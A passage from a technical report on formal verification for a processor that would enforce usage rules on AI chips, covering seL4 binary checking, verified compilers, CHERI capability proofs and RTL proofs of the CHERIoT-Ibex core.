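No values satisfy all four conditions, so the function and its binary match. If GCC had wrongly chosen `slt`, which treats the numbers as signed, the solver would find a counterexample, such as `used` at 2^63 and `limit` at 10^15. The C code returns 0 for these values, but the binary would treat 2^63 as negative and return 1, which would let the chip keep running.

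When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the called function matches its binary and checks that separately. It can unroll a loop that runs a small fixed number of times. For other loops, it looks for a relation between the variables in the source and those in the binary, then proves by induction that each iteration preserves it. The search need not be correct, because a wrong guess only makes the later check fail.

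### Which seL4 binaries have a proof now

Sewell, Myreen and Klein applied the method in 2013 to all 9,500 lines of C that the earlier proof covered. They left out the kernel's assembly routines and the volatile accesses that control hardware. The omission is tolerable for the kernel because it leaves most devices to other programs. A rule checker verified in the same way would have no proof for its most important instruction, the one that controls the hardware.

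The original tool worked on 32-bit Arm. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports success for every function at GCC's optimisation level 1 and for many at level 2, where GCC rewrites code more aggressively. The team extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V in 2021. This was difficult because the number of states the solvers must consider grows exponentially with word size.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists both architectures as having correct compilation. But as of May 2026, the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations shows binary correctness for only one, the 32-bit Arm version on the Sabre Lite board.

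The difference probably comes from the age of the RISC-V result. Spinale, who is rewriting the comparison tool, says the tool must first catch up with changes in both seL4 and GCC. In September 2025 the new version could check a proposed match but could not yet search for one. Support for 64-bit Arm and full support for level 2 were still goals, and the Foundation's March 2026 roadmap does not list binary verification as a planned project. A team building a RISC-V guarantee processor today should therefore assume that its kernel binary has no current proof.

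### Rust and CHERI

ACE's Rust code has no comparable option. Zhao and colleagues note that Rust's compiler is large and unverified, and has produced memory-unsafe binaries from code that had passed its safety checks. The seL4 project supports Rust for programs that run on top of the kernel, so a guarantee processor's designers might well want to use Rust, but would then have to trust the compiler or examine its output.

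IsaBIL, which Griffin, Dongol and Raad published in 2025, could help with the second option. It translates binaries into a language defined in Isabelle/HOL, where a person can prove that the code is correct or contains a particular error. It works on RISC-V and x86 binaries compiled from C, C++ or Rust, even without the source code. An outside auditor could in principle use it on a small piece of secret firmware, but not realistically on all of NVIDIA's GSP firmware.

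Neither CompCert nor CakeML lists CHERI as a target. Adding it to Pancake would be hard because Pancake treats every pointer as an ordinary machine word. This keeps Pancake's definition short but conflicts with CHERI's rule that a program can't make a pointer from a number. CompCert might be easier to adapt because its model already separates pointers from numbers, but its developers would still have to define the new instructions and redo many of the proofs.

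### What a team could use today

| Tool | What it could compile | Where the compilation proof ends | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC with seL4's binary check | The kernel, on one 32-bit Arm board | Machine code, without assembly routines and hardware accesses | The tool needs updating for newer kernels and compilers |
| CompCert | A rule checker in C, on Arm or RISC-V | Abstract assembly code | Commercial licence; slower than GCC |
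| CakeML | Programs without strict deadlines, such as a licence parser | Machine code | Garbage collection; no direct access to devices |
| Pancake | Drivers and a rule checker | Machine code, for the main function | Repeated calls not yet covered; no concurrency |
| Rust's compiler | Programs on seL4, or the ACE monitor | No proof | Large, unverified compiler |

CakeML and Pancake are free software. CompCert's source is public, but commercial users need a paid licence, as a reader's comment on microkerneldude's post notes. A chip company could easily afford the licence, but restrictions on use could be a bigger nuisance for an agreement between rival states, because every party would want to rebuild the binary and compare it with the one on the chip.

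Speed matters less for a rule checker than for most software. Code compiled with CompCert runs about 10 percent slower than code compiled with GCC at optimisation level 1, and the gap is wider for heavy matrix calculations because CompCert lacks loop optimisations. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) adds one such optimisation, with a proof, and narrows the gap significantly. A rule checker that ran 1,000 instructions a thousand times a second would use about 0.1 percent of a simple 1-gigahertz core, so even a program twice as slow would be acceptable. Encryption would need faster code, but the proposals already allow separate hardware for it.

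Pancake looks like the best fit for the rule checker once its theorem covers repeated calls. Until then, CompCert is the more mature choice. The choice is harder for the kernel. A team could compile seL4 with CompCert and accept the loss of speed, but it would have to reconcile two models of C. Updating the binary check for RISC-V would probably take less work, because the team could keep the existing kernel proof.

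A verified compiler is the better choice for rules that are updated often. Its theorem applies to each new version as soon as it is compiled, whereas translation validation has to run again for every binary and may fail on a correct one because a solver doesn't reach an answer. The new source would still need its own proof. Delays from validation would matter much less for a kernel that changes once a year than for rules that change every three months.

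If a team compiled the rule checker with CompCert and the kernel with GCC, the processor would have to match two separate models of RISC-V. CompCert's developers wrote their own mathematical model of the relevant parts of the RISC-V manual, while seL4's binary check relies on a model in HOL4.

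## CHERI security proofs at the instruction-set level

Engineers can avoid mismatched models of a processor by writing one precise instruction-set specification and generating the other models from it. The developers of CHERI have worked this way since 2014. They used the generated models to prove that a program on a CHERI processor cannot give itself access to memory beyond what it can already reach, even if an attacker controls every instruction it runs. On a guarantee processor, this protection would be most useful for the code that reads messages from other machines.

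### Confining the parser

On Morello, a CHERI capability has 128 bits plus the hidden tag. Half the bits hold an address, and the rest hold compressed bounds, permissions and an object type. Separate permissions control loading data, storing data, executing instructions, loading capabilities and storing capabilities.

The object type is used for sealing. A program can't change a sealed capability or use it to access memory. It can only pass the capability on or invoke it as part of a pair with matching object types, one pointing to code and the other to data. The processor then jumps to the address in the code capability and unseals both. This lets one component call another at a fixed entry point without being able to read the other's data.

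Suppose the rule checker uses a separate parser to read the usage logs that other chips attach to their data. It could give the parser these capabilities:

| Capability | What it covers | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The log that has just arrived | Loading data |
| Result | 16 bytes for the new total | Loading and storing data |
| Working memory | The parser's own variables | Loading and storing data |
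| Code | The parser's instructions | Executing |
| Return | The rule checker's entry point and its data, as a sealed pair | Invoking |

The capability for the enable register stays in the rule checker's data. If a bug makes the parser write 20 bytes into the result, the processor stops it at the 17th byte and runs an exception handler. An attacker might instead put the address of the enable register in the log and make the parser use it as a pointer. The address would be plain data with no tag, so the processor would block any store through it.

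If the exception handler discarded the bad message and let the AI chip continue, the owner could deliberately send malformed logs to keep usage out of the total. The rule checker should therefore withhold permission if the parser crashes.

Older code can still use plain addresses, which the processor checks against a default capability. If that default covered all of memory, the parser would not be confined. Recompiling C code to use capabilities for every pointer avoids this problem and usually takes few changes. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues report in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* that porting the FreeBSD operating system changed 0.18 percent of the lines in the kernel and 0.04 percent in the rest of the system.

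### One specification, several uses

Processor makers usually define an ISA in a long manual that mixes prose with informal pseudocode. Nobody can run the manual, so companies write a separate model for testing, and the two may disagree. Sail is a language for ISA specifications that engineers can read and computers can execute. In simplified form, the specification of a data store through a capability `c` looks like this:

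```
if not tag(c)               then trap
if sealed(c)                then trap
if not permits_store(c)     then trap
if address < base(c)        then trap
if address + size > top(c)  then trap
memory[address] := value
clear the tag at address
```

The CHERI manual includes each instruction's Sail code, so the specification serves as documentation. Sail's tools also turn the specification into an emulator, a program that behaves like the processor. Nienhuis and colleagues report that the emulator for CHERI-MIPS, the first CHERI architecture, could start FreeBSD in about four minutes. When FreeBSD got stuck while starting on a new multicore processor, the team suspected the hardware, but the emulator reproduced the problem and they traced it to a kernel bug.

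An emulator can also act as a test oracle, which supplies the expected result for each test. Engineers run the same instructions on the emulator and the hardware, and if the results differ, at least one is wrong. A few thousand automatically generated tests covered almost all the instruction behaviour in the CHERI-MIPS specification and exposed a security flaw in the hardware.

The tools also translate the specification into definitions for theorem provers. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI Rigorous Engineering* lists Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq among the targets. *Sail RISC-V* describes a hardware-verification version still in progress. RISC-V International has adopted the Sail model of RISC-V as its official formal reference.

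In principle, the team that compiles its kernel with GCC and its rule checker with CompCert could use Sail to generate both the HOL4 model for seL4's binary check and the Rocq model for CompCert from the same text. Someone would still have to connect the generated models to the existing proofs, and nobody has verified the translation from Sail to the provers. Sail has no independent mathematical definition to check the translation against, according to the Morello researchers' post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog.

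### What a program can reach

CHERI's central theorem concerns the capabilities a program could obtain, which may include some that are not in its registers. For example, if a program holds a capability for a table that contains another capability, it can load the second one later.

The definition starts with an order. For two valid, unsealed capabilities of the same type, c ≤ d means that c has no more authority than d:

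bounds(c) ⊆ bounds(d) and permissions(c) ⊆ permissions(d)

The address does not matter, because a program may move a pointer freely as long as it does not use the pointer outside its bounds. A sealed capability is comparable only to itself and to invalid capabilities, which have no authority.

The reachable set Reach(s) of a state s is then the smallest set that follows these rules:

1. It contains every valid capability in a register that the program can access.
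2. If it contains an unsealed capability that permits loading capabilities, it also contains every valid capability stored within that one's bounds.
3. If it contains d, it contains every valid c with c ≤ d.
4. If it contains a capability and the authority to seal or unseal it, it also contains the result.

Reachable capability monotonicity is the theorem that this set never grows. If a program runs from state s to state s′ without passing control to another domain, then:

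Reach(s′) ⊆ Reach(s)

In CHERI-MIPS, the theorem holds only if the program cannot reach the permission to access system registers. Control passes to another domain when the program invokes a sealed pair of capabilities or causes an exception.

It also follows that if no capability in Reach(s) permits a store to address a, a program in user mode cannot change the value at a before control leaves its domain. When a is the address of the enable register, the guarantee holds whatever code the parser runs, even if an attacker has replaced all of it.

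The protection depends on which capabilities the parser can reach at the start. Suppose the programmer gave the parser permission to load capabilities from its working memory, and an earlier program had left a pointer to the rule checker's data there. The parser could load that pointer, use it to load the capability for the enable register, and restart the AI chip. The theorem would still hold, because the register was reachable from the beginning. The processor creates capabilities for all of memory at start-up, and the loader and other trusted software must divide them correctly, so someone has to check that software.

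### Proof by cases over instructions

The proof shows that no single instruction can add to the reachable set. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length. The main cases are:

| Instruction | Why it adds nothing |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on numbers | It creates no valid capability |
| Narrow a capability | The result is ≤ the original, so rule 3 already includes it |
| Load a capability | The program needed a reachable capability for that memory, so rule 2 already includes the loaded one |
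| Store a capability | It only copies something the program already had |
| Store data | It clears the tag, which can only remove capabilities |
| Seal or unseal | Rule 4 already includes the result |
| Invoke a sealed pair, or cause an exception | Control leaves the domain, so the theorem no longer applies |

Each argument is short, but a real ISA has many instructions, and any of them could be an exception. Nienhuis and colleagues mapped about 180 CHERI-MIPS instructions to nine abstract actions, such as storing data or restricting a capability. They proved in Isabelle that each instruction obeys the rules for its actions, and that any ISA obeying those rules has the monotonicity property. Custom automation handled most of the instructions that do not use capabilities directly.

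Morello was much larger because it extends a full commercial Arm architecture. Bauereiss and colleagues translated Arm's specification into Sail and then into Isabelle. They replaced the nine actions with four simpler properties that any CHERI instruction should have. Most importantly, an instruction must legally derive from its inputs every capability it writes to a register, and a suitable capability must authorise every memory access.

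| | CHERI-MIPS | Morello |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | About 7,000 lines | 62,000 lines, or 210,000 after translation |
| Proof | 33,000 lines, 16,000 of them generated | About 54,500 lines, 37,000 of them generated |
| Time to check the proof | 25 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes of processor time |
| Effort | About 3 person-years | About 2 person-years, after nearly 2 of preparation |

The Morello specification was about nine times as long, yet the main proof took less work. The team also kept up with weekly changes while Arm was still designing the architecture. Updates to an ISA therefore need not make its proof obsolete, provided people with the right expertise maintain the automation.

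### Flaws that survived expert review

CHERI-MIPS was already fairly mature when the proof work began, but the researchers found six kinds of flaw in its formal model. For example, some ordinary store instructions could write one byte past the end of the permitted region. An instruction for building capabilities gave them the wrong base address. The instruction for invoking sealed pairs exposed the unsealed code capability to the caller, which broke the isolation between the two components.

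The first of these could have broken the parser's confinement. If the enable register came directly after the result area, the parser could have overwritten the register's first byte. A proof that the hardware met that specification would not have caught the flaw.

The researchers also found a mistake that a proof on paper had not revealed. The CHERI designers had written down a security property describing how to protect a trusted component from untrusted code, but the property implied that the component would lose access to its own memory when it started running.

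The Morello proof revealed three flaws that would have violated monotonicity, and Arm fixed them before sending the chip for manufacture. Automatically generated tests found further bugs in the specification and in implementations, but none affected the security of capabilities.

### What the Morello proof leaves out

Bauereiss and colleagues proved their theorem about Morello's instruction set, and they do not claim that Morello itself is secure. They considered verifying the hardware an extremely challenging task in its own right. They also assume that no external debugger is attached and that software has disabled the privileged instructions that create capabilities. The first assumption matters for an AI chip because its owner has physical access. If the chip left the factory with a working debug port, the owner might use it to bypass capability protection without contradicting the theorem.

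Capabilities contain virtual addresses, and the proof assumes that the translation to physical addresses stays fixed. A kernel that changed the page tables could make the parser's 16-byte result area refer to the enable register. So on a processor with virtual memory, people must still verify the kernel separately or trust it. The Morello proof also covers only one core at a time, excludes components outside the ISA such as the interrupt controller, and relies on an automatic solver for one step.

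The ISA leaves out timing. CHERIoT's *Meltdown style vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a flaw in CHERIoT-Ibex, a small RISC-V core with CHERI. The flaw allowed a timing attack like Meltdown, which reads protected memory indirectly. The core's simple, in-order design was not enough to prevent the leak. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

*SCHERI* (2026) covers processors that run faster by guessing what a program will do next and executing instructions early. It gives a design for doing this securely on CHERI, and a proof of its security, for programs that follow the constant-time policy, which requires that secrets not affect timing. Such work could help protect the guarantee processor's signing key.

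A correct ISA also doesn't guarantee that the software inside a compartment is correct. As on seL4, a fully confined parser could still report a total that is too low.

### After control leaves the parser

Monotonicity stops applying when the parser returns to the rule checker, because invoking a sealed pair is meant to grant new authority. The rule checker then holds the capability for the enable register and could pass it to other code by mistake.

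This kind of mistake has happened in trusted code. Rosemeyer found that the unsealing code in CHERIoT's operating system leaked a pointer to the unsealed object while handling an exception. The leak could happen even on a processor that obeyed every CHERI rule.

Two newer projects have proved properties that still hold after the change of domain. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that one example component stays protected when it runs alongside arbitrary untrusted code. The proof uses the full single-core Morello model, but a guarantee processor would need a new proof for its own components.

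*Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) studies CHERIoT more generally. CHERIoT combines a small RISC-V design with an operating system that divides software into compartments. Calls between compartments go through the switcher, a privileged routine that replaces the caller's capabilities with those of the compartment it is calling. The researchers wrote a version of the switcher in about 150 lines of assembly code and proved in Rocq that it keeps compartments apart.

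Rousseau and colleagues proved that two measures together prevent a compartment from keeping a capability it borrowed. CHERI can mark the capability as local, so that a program can store it only in registers or on the stack, and the switcher clears the compartment's stack when the compartment returns. This result would be useful for the parser, because a parser that kept its capability for the result area after returning could report a correct total, wait for the rule checker to approve it, and lower the number the next time it ran.

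They also proved that two untrusted compartments cannot combine their capabilities if neither can call the other and they cannot exchange capabilities through shared memory. A designer could use this to isolate a log parser from a licence parser, even if the same attacker had taken over both.

Griotte's machine is a simplified version of CHERIoT, so its proof does not cover the complete ISA or the code that ships with CHERIoT. *Cerisier* (2026), which develops similar reasoning for attestation, also uses an idealised machine. Each existing proof therefore establishes a basic property of a complete ISA, a stronger property of a single example, or general results about a simplified machine.

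### The RISC-V standard

Neither MIPS nor Arm is the obvious choice for an open guarantee processor, and the proofs for those architectures do not carry over automatically to CHERI on RISC-V. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set a target of August 2025 for approving a standard. That November, the CHERIoT (2025) release notes still referred to drafts of the standard, and CHERIoT's developers were considering how to use features from those drafts in their design.

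The draft from RISC-V International (2024) is marked "Stable", which means anything could still change but large changes are unlikely. It states monotonicity as a rule in prose, but nobody appears to have published a proof that all of the draft's instructions obey the rule. The CHERI-MIPS manual stated a similar rule but did not make clear whether unsealing a capability counted as increasing its authority.

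A proof for the RISC-V draft should be easier than the one for Morello because RISC-V has a smaller base ISA, its ratification plan includes a Sail model, and Bauereiss and colleagues designed their four properties for CHERI architectures in general. However, the draft allows several capability formats, so the proof would have to cover the one used in the chosen processor, along with any optional extensions the designers selected. One such extension is for building capabilities, and the CHERI-MIPS version of that operation had the wrong base address.

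CHERIoT is further along. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) cites security properties that researchers have proved for CHERIoT's Sail model. Vijayaraghavan's *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (2025) describes a separate CHERIoT specification in the Guru framework.

### Checking an accelerator's memory accesses

All these theorems concern instructions on the main processor, so an accelerator with direct memory access could bypass the protections they prove. If it could write a block of data and leave the tag set, it could forge a capability that the processor would accept as genuine. Morello prevents this by not letting accelerators write valid capabilities, but that does not stop them from reading or overwriting ordinary data.

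*Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) proposes the CapChecker, a hardware component between an accelerator and memory. Before a job starts, the processor sends the CapChecker a capability for each buffer the accelerator may use. The CapChecker rejects any capability without a valid tag and keeps the rest in a table that the accelerator cannot access. For every memory request, the CapChecker looks up the matching capability and blocks the request if it exceeds that capability's bounds or permissions. Every permitted write clears the tag in memory.

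The CapChecker needs one entry for a 40-megabyte matrix. An IOMMU, the usual protection against direct memory access, would need about 9,800 because it works in pages of typically 4,096 bytes, although larger pages can reduce the number. In tests with 19 kinds of accelerator on reprogrammable hardware, the CapChecker slowed the system by 1.4 percent on average and increased circuit area by about 15 percent.

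How finely the CapChecker can separate buffers depends on the accelerator. If each buffer has its own connection, the CapChecker can tell which buffer a request is meant for. If all requests share a connection, the driver has to put a buffer number in the top 8 bits of each address. A faulty calculation inside the accelerator could change that number, so the only firm guarantee in that case is that one job can't access another job's memory.

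Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are most of the chips that AI governance proposals are about, because those chips manage their own memory in more complex ways. They consider Cerebras's AI chips a better fit because the main processor assigns all of those chips' memory. Speed could also be an obstacle. A checker that handled one 64-byte request per cycle at 1 gigahertz would pass 64 gigabytes a second, so an H100 would need about 50 checkers to match its memory bandwidth.

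The idea may be more practical for the guarantee processor's network card and encryption engine, because they could use a few fixed buffers. In the earlier attack on seL4, a compromised driver used the network card to overwrite a page table. The CapChecker would block that write unless the driver could supply a genuine capability for the page table. But Cheng and colleagues assume the driver is trustworthy, so their analysis does not cover this attack.

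The CapChecker paper also assumes that the hardware is correct. It expresses its security goal mathematically, but its evidence that the CapChecker meets that goal is tests and an analysis of known types of memory error, not a machine-checked proof. To connect the CapChecker to the monotonicity theorem, someone would have to prove from its RTL that no request can bypass it and that every accelerator write clears the tag.

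## Hardware proofs for the Ibex, CHERIoT-Ibex and CVA6-CHERI cores

Unlike the CapChecker, the small CHERI processor CHERIoT-Ibex has a proof at the RTL. It is Microsoft's version of Ibex, an open-source 32-bit RISC-V core that the non-profit lowRISC maintains and OpenTitan uses. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, proved that the core's RTL makes the same sequence of memory reads and writes as its Sail specification. Any security property of the specification that concerns those reads and writes therefore also holds for the RTL, except for features the proof leaves out.

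The core is a good candidate for formal verification because it is simple. By default it has a three-stage pipeline, so it works on a few instructions at a time, and it has no branch predictor, virtual memory or cache.

### Turning the specification into a circuit

Hardware model checkers read SystemVerilog, a language engineers use to write RTL, but not Sail. In an earlier Oxford project, Gao (2021) and Tom Melham translated part of the CHERI specification by hand to verify a larger core, CHERI-Flute. They found several bugs but covered only instructions that succeed, because an instruction could fail in more than a dozen ways and translating them all would have taken too long.

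Ploix and colleagues built a compiler to do the translation. It turns the specification into a circuit that computes the effect of one instruction in a single step:

Spec(state, inputs) = next state

The state is the contents of the processor's registers. The inputs are the instruction, any interrupts, and any data that will arrive from memory. The circuit also outputs the instruction's memory request. For the store that halts the AI chip, the request consists of the enable register's address, a value of 0, and a write signal.

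The theorem refers to a modified copy of Microsoft's specification. In a few places, the original required one behaviour where the RISC-V manual allows several, such as the value the processor records after a breakpoint. The researchers relaxed these rules and removed extensions that the core does not use. They are confident that their copy complies with RISC-V, but an auditor would have to compare it with the original. The auditor would also have to trust the compiler, which the researchers tested but did not verify.

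### Following an instruction through the core

The specification finishes an instruction in one step, but the core takes several cycles and works on other instructions at the same time. Ploix and colleagues therefore added a pipeline follower, a set of registers that exists only for the proof. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the follower saves the result from the specification circuit. It then moves and waits with the instruction. Whenever the core updates a register or sends a request to memory, the model checker compares the update or request with the saved result.

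The team checked each type of instruction this way, including illegal ones, and found most of the bugs at this step. However, a fault in the pipeline could still corrupt a register between two instructions, and both would pass. The researchers closed this gap with what they call continuity properties. Let sₙ be the state of the hardware at the nth check, iₙ the inputs, and abs(s) the registers as a programmer would see them. The continuity properties establish that for every n:

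abs(sₙ₊₁) = Spec(abs(sₙ), iₙ)

Two more results complete the argument. First, between checks, the core sends exactly the memory requests that the specification requires, in the same order. The second result is liveness, which here means that there is always another check. Without it, a core could pass many checks, never reach the next one, and behave arbitrarily from then on.

The final claim is that if the core and the specification start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they perform the same memory operations in the same order forever. Stating the claim in terms of memory makes it easier to audit, because the signals between the core and memory follow a published protocol, whereas the function abs depends on the researchers' interpretation of the core's internal signals, and that interpretation could be wrong. A claim about memory also suits a guarantee processor, because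 a write to the enable register is a memory operation.

The core's one known difference from the specification is that it sometimes clears a capability's tag when the specification would keep it. This cannot give an attacker more access, but a correct program could in principle lose a pointer it needs.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers gave a pen-and-paper argument that these results together imply the final claim. Ploix has since verified that implication with the theorem prover Lean 4.

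### How k-induction works

Most of these proofs use k-induction. Suppose the AI chip has stopped and restarts if a one-bit register, B, becomes 1. B and another register, A, both start at 0. In each cycle, B copies A, and A loads a 0. The property to prove is that B is always 0.

Ordinary induction, where k is 1, assumes that B is 0 in one cycle and tries to show that B is 0 in the next. It fails here:

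| Cycle | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The real circuit never reaches the state in cycle 1, because A is never 1. But the assumption constrains only B, so the model checker has to consider every value of A.

With k set to 2, the model checker assumes that B is 0 for two cycles in a row. Whatever A held in cycle 1, it holds 0 in cycle 2, so B is 0 in cycle 3. The model checker also confirms that B is 0 in the first two cycles after a reset. Together, these checks prove that B is 0 forever. In general, if P is the property, the two parts are:

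- Base: P holds in the first k states after a reset.
- Step: if P holds in any k consecutive states, it holds in the next one.

Adding a signal that can freeze both registers makes the proof fail for every k, because the model checker can start with A at 1, freeze the circuit for any number of cycles, and then release it. The proof for B succeeds if we first prove the invariant that A is always 0. Ordinary induction is enough for this, because A either keeps its 0 or loads another.

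Real cores freeze like this whenever they wait for memory, so Ploix and colleagues needed many invariants. They found nearly all of these by hand, studying false counterexamples like the one in the table.

### Decoding a compressed capability

The most important invariant concerns how CHERIoT stores bounds. A CHERIoT capability has 64 bits plus its tag. The address takes 32 of them, which leaves too little room for a full base and top. The capability instead stores two 9-bit numbers, B and T, and an exponent, E, which the processor combines with the address to compute the bounds.

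Suppose a parser holds a capability for a usage log, with address 12,000, E = 3, B = 400 and T = 188. The processor decodes it as follows:

1. It divides the address by 2³, because an exponent of 3 means that the bounds count in units of 8 bytes. The result is 1,500.
2. It splits the result into blocks of 512 units, the most that 9 bits can count. Since 1,500 = 2 × 512 + 476, the address is at unit 476 of block 2.
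3. It compares 476 with B. Because 476 is not less than 400, the base is in the same block, at (2 × 512 + 400) × 8 = 11,392.
4. It compares T with B. Because 188 is less than 400, the top is one block after the base, at (3 × 512 + 188) × 8 = 13,792.

The capability therefore covers 2,400 bytes. If the program moves the pointer to 13,000, the address is at unit 89 of block 3. Since 89 is less than 400, the processor places the base in the previous block and gets the same bounds as before.

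If the pointer moves to 16,096, however, it is at unit 476 of block 3. The same steps then give a base of 15,488 and a top of 17,888, so the capability covers a different part of memory. To prevent this, the processor has to check whether the bounds have changed whenever a capability's address changes, and clear the tag if they have. CHERI's designers call this a representability check.

Decoding is slow, so CHERIoT-Ibex saves the block adjustments from steps 3 and 4 alongside each capability. The specification has no such saved values, so Ploix and colleagues had to prove that they are correct everywhere in the core. They split the proof by component, showing that each component starts with well-formed capabilities and stores and passes on only well-formed ones as long as it receives well-formed ones. This split reduced the proof's running time to about two minutes.

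### About 30 bugs

The work revealed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the parts Microsoft had added to Ibex for CHERI. Four of the bugs broke monotonicity according to the paper's introduction, but five did according to its detailed account.

| Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|
| An illegal instruction for loading a capability still sent its request to memory | The core could change the loaded capability's address without a representability check |
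| The check on a capability's upper bound could wrap around | A program could access memory outside its bounds |
| The core made an error when removing permissions from a loaded capability | The capability could gain permissions |
| The instruction for narrowing bounds did not check the lower one | The new capability could start below the old one |
| An interrupt could arrive just after a jump to an address out of bounds | The core saved a code capability whose bounds had moved |

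The first of these occurred only when memory responded slowly and the loaded capability arrived just as another instruction finished. The core then merged the two addresses with a bitwise OR. Merging 12,000 with 4,096 gives 16,096, which is the address change that altered the bounds in the example.

The wrap-around can be explained with arithmetic alone. When a program accesses w bytes at address a, the last byte must be below the capability's top, t. The core tested this by comparing a with t − w. For a 4-byte write to the usage log, t − w is 13,788, so the core correctly blocked writes to any higher address.

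A capability with a base and a top of 0 covers no memory. For this capability, the subtraction gives 0 − 4, which wraps to 4,294,967,292 in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic. Almost every address is below that number, so a program with such a capability and permission to store data could have written a 1 to the enable register.

Comparing a + w with t avoids the problem if the sum has 33 bits and so cannot wrap. In the C function `may_run`, the addition was unsafe, not the subtraction. The core's designers needed several attempts to fix the bug.

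The design was still at an early stage when the work began, and Ploix and colleagues expect ordinary testing would have found some of the bugs. They doubt it would have found many of the more interesting ones, which appear only when several instructions interact.

### What the CHERIoT-Ibex proof leaves out

| Exclusion | Why it could matter on a guarantee processor |
|---|---|
| Debug mode | A debugger can access all of memory |
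| Bus errors | The proof assumes that memory never reports an error |
| Results of multiplication and division | A wrong product could make a usage total too low |
| Some control registers, including performance counters | A program that relied on them could get wrong values |
| Bit-manipulation instructions | The verified configuration turns them off, and another team found a bug in some of them |
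| Memory delays of more than 10 cycles | The enable register could be on a slower connection |

Debug mode is the most serious exclusion, for the same reason as on Morello. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* (2026), a certification record for the core, confirms that the processor skips all CHERI checks in this mode. Software cannot turn it on, but an external debugger can. Chip makers are expected to disable the debug unit permanently with fuses or restrict what it can do, so an auditor would have to check the finished chip as well as the RTL.

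The time limit on memory may be the easiest exclusion to remove. According to a commit in the Ibex repository, most of the memory properties for plain Ibex now hold however long memory takes to respond. Liveness proofs will always need some such assumption, because a core waiting for a reply that never comes cannot continue.

The proof also assumes that the core and the specification start in matching states and that every tagged capability arriving from memory is well formed. Ploix and colleagues point out that a faulty device with direct memory access could break the second assumption.

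The certification record describes one way a device could corrupt a capability without detection. On a narrow memory bus, the core stores a capability in two halves, each with its own tag bit. To save space, a chip designer might keep only one tag bit for both halves. A network card could then overwrite the first half just before the core stored the second, and the second store would mark the mixture as genuine. The memory controller, which the core's proof does not cover, has to prevent this.

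The proof covers one version of the RTL in one configuration, and commercial chips already differ from it. The first CHERIoT chip, ICENI, came back from the factory in early 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) describes a CHERIoT-Ibex core that runs at up to 250 megahertz and has extra features, including some that make interrupts more predictable. A team that wanted to use ICENI would need to rerun the proofs with these features included. CHERIoT also has a second core, Kudu. Much of the proof would need new invariants for Kudu because its six-stage pipeline can start two instructions at once.

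### VeriCHERI and the timing leak

*VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2024) verified the same core without an instruction-set specification, by checking directly whether a program could read or change memory that its capabilities do not cover.

Instead of checking every program and every arrangement of capabilities, they let the model checker choose any address, p. Let protected(p) mean that no capability available to the running program allows access to p. The first three properties are:

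- Integrity: if protected(p), the core does not write to p.
- Confidentiality: if protected(p), the core does not read from p.
- Monotonicity: if protected(p), then protected(p) also holds in the next cycle, unless the program hands over control.

If p is the enable register's address and the program is the parser, the first and third properties together mean that the parser can never write to the register. The proof also covers every other address, because the model checker allowed p to be any address.

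To define protected(p), the researchers had to find every place in the core that can hold a capability. Each time they missed one, the model checker returned a false counterexample that pointed to it. They found 40, including one buffer in the pipeline.

The search for counterexamples also found real faults. The setup guide gave the wrong polarity for the signal that turns on CHERI, so an engineer who followed it could have built a chip with the protection turned off. The core also wrote each capability to memory in two steps but checked the bounds only for the first. Ploix and colleagues believe the second fault is the wrap-around bug they found, although the two papers describe the cause differently.

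After fixes, the integrity property held, and so did confidentiality for ordinary data. Confidentiality failed for instructions because the core fetched an instruction from outside the permitted bounds before raising an exception. This need not be a leak if the core discards the instruction without revealing anything about it.

To find out, the researchers compared two copies of the core that were identical except for the contents of protected memory. If the registers visible to the program ever differed in the same cycle, information must have leaked. seL4's confidentiality theorem also compares two runs, but its model leaves out time. VeriCHERI compares the two copies cycle by cycle, and it found the Meltdown-style flaw:

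1. The attacker's program jumps to a protected address.
2. The core fetches the word stored there and begins to raise an exception.
3. Two bits of that word affect how long the exception takes.
4. The program measures the delay, or reads it from a performance counter, and learns something about the two bits.

The leak would reveal only part of a signing key, but an attacker could repeat it for any other protected word in memory.

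The proof by Ploix and colleagues could not have revealed this leak, because the specification leaves out timing. The core raises the correct exception and then continues correctly, so it matches the specification whether the exception is fast or slow.

The researchers fixed the leak by keeping illegally fetched instructions out of the core, and the comparison of the two copies then succeeded. No check took longer than 31 minutes, and the whole project took about two person-months. *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL* (Müller, 2026) describes a published guide for adapting the properties to other CHERI cores.

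According to the CHERI Alliance's record, the timing result applies only when caches are off. With caches on, timing can reveal protected data, but a program still cannot change that data. This would put the signing key at risk but not the enable register, as with seL4's timing channels.

VeriCHERI cannot replace a functional proof, because a core that added numbers incorrectly, or never carried out the store that halts the chip, would still satisfy all of VeriCHERI's properties. Certification of the core relies on both proofs, which makes sense as long as they cover the same version and settings of the core.

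### Plain Ibex and the version in OpenTitan

Ploix and colleagues also applied their method to plain Ibex, which has physical memory protection (PMP) instead of capabilities. With PMP, software divides memory into a small number of regions and sets permissions for each, and the core checks every access against them. The team found a bug in Ibex even though engineers had already tested it extensively. If software changed a PMP setting with a certain type of instruction, the core checked the next instruction fetch against the old setting.

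The original Ibex proof needed an expensive commercial model checker. In January 2026, lowRISC's *Open source correctness proof for Ibex* announced that the whole proof now also runs on free tools. The proof consists of about 900 properties and takes less than 45 minutes to run on a good machine. For each property, the model checker can also produce a certificate that other software can verify.

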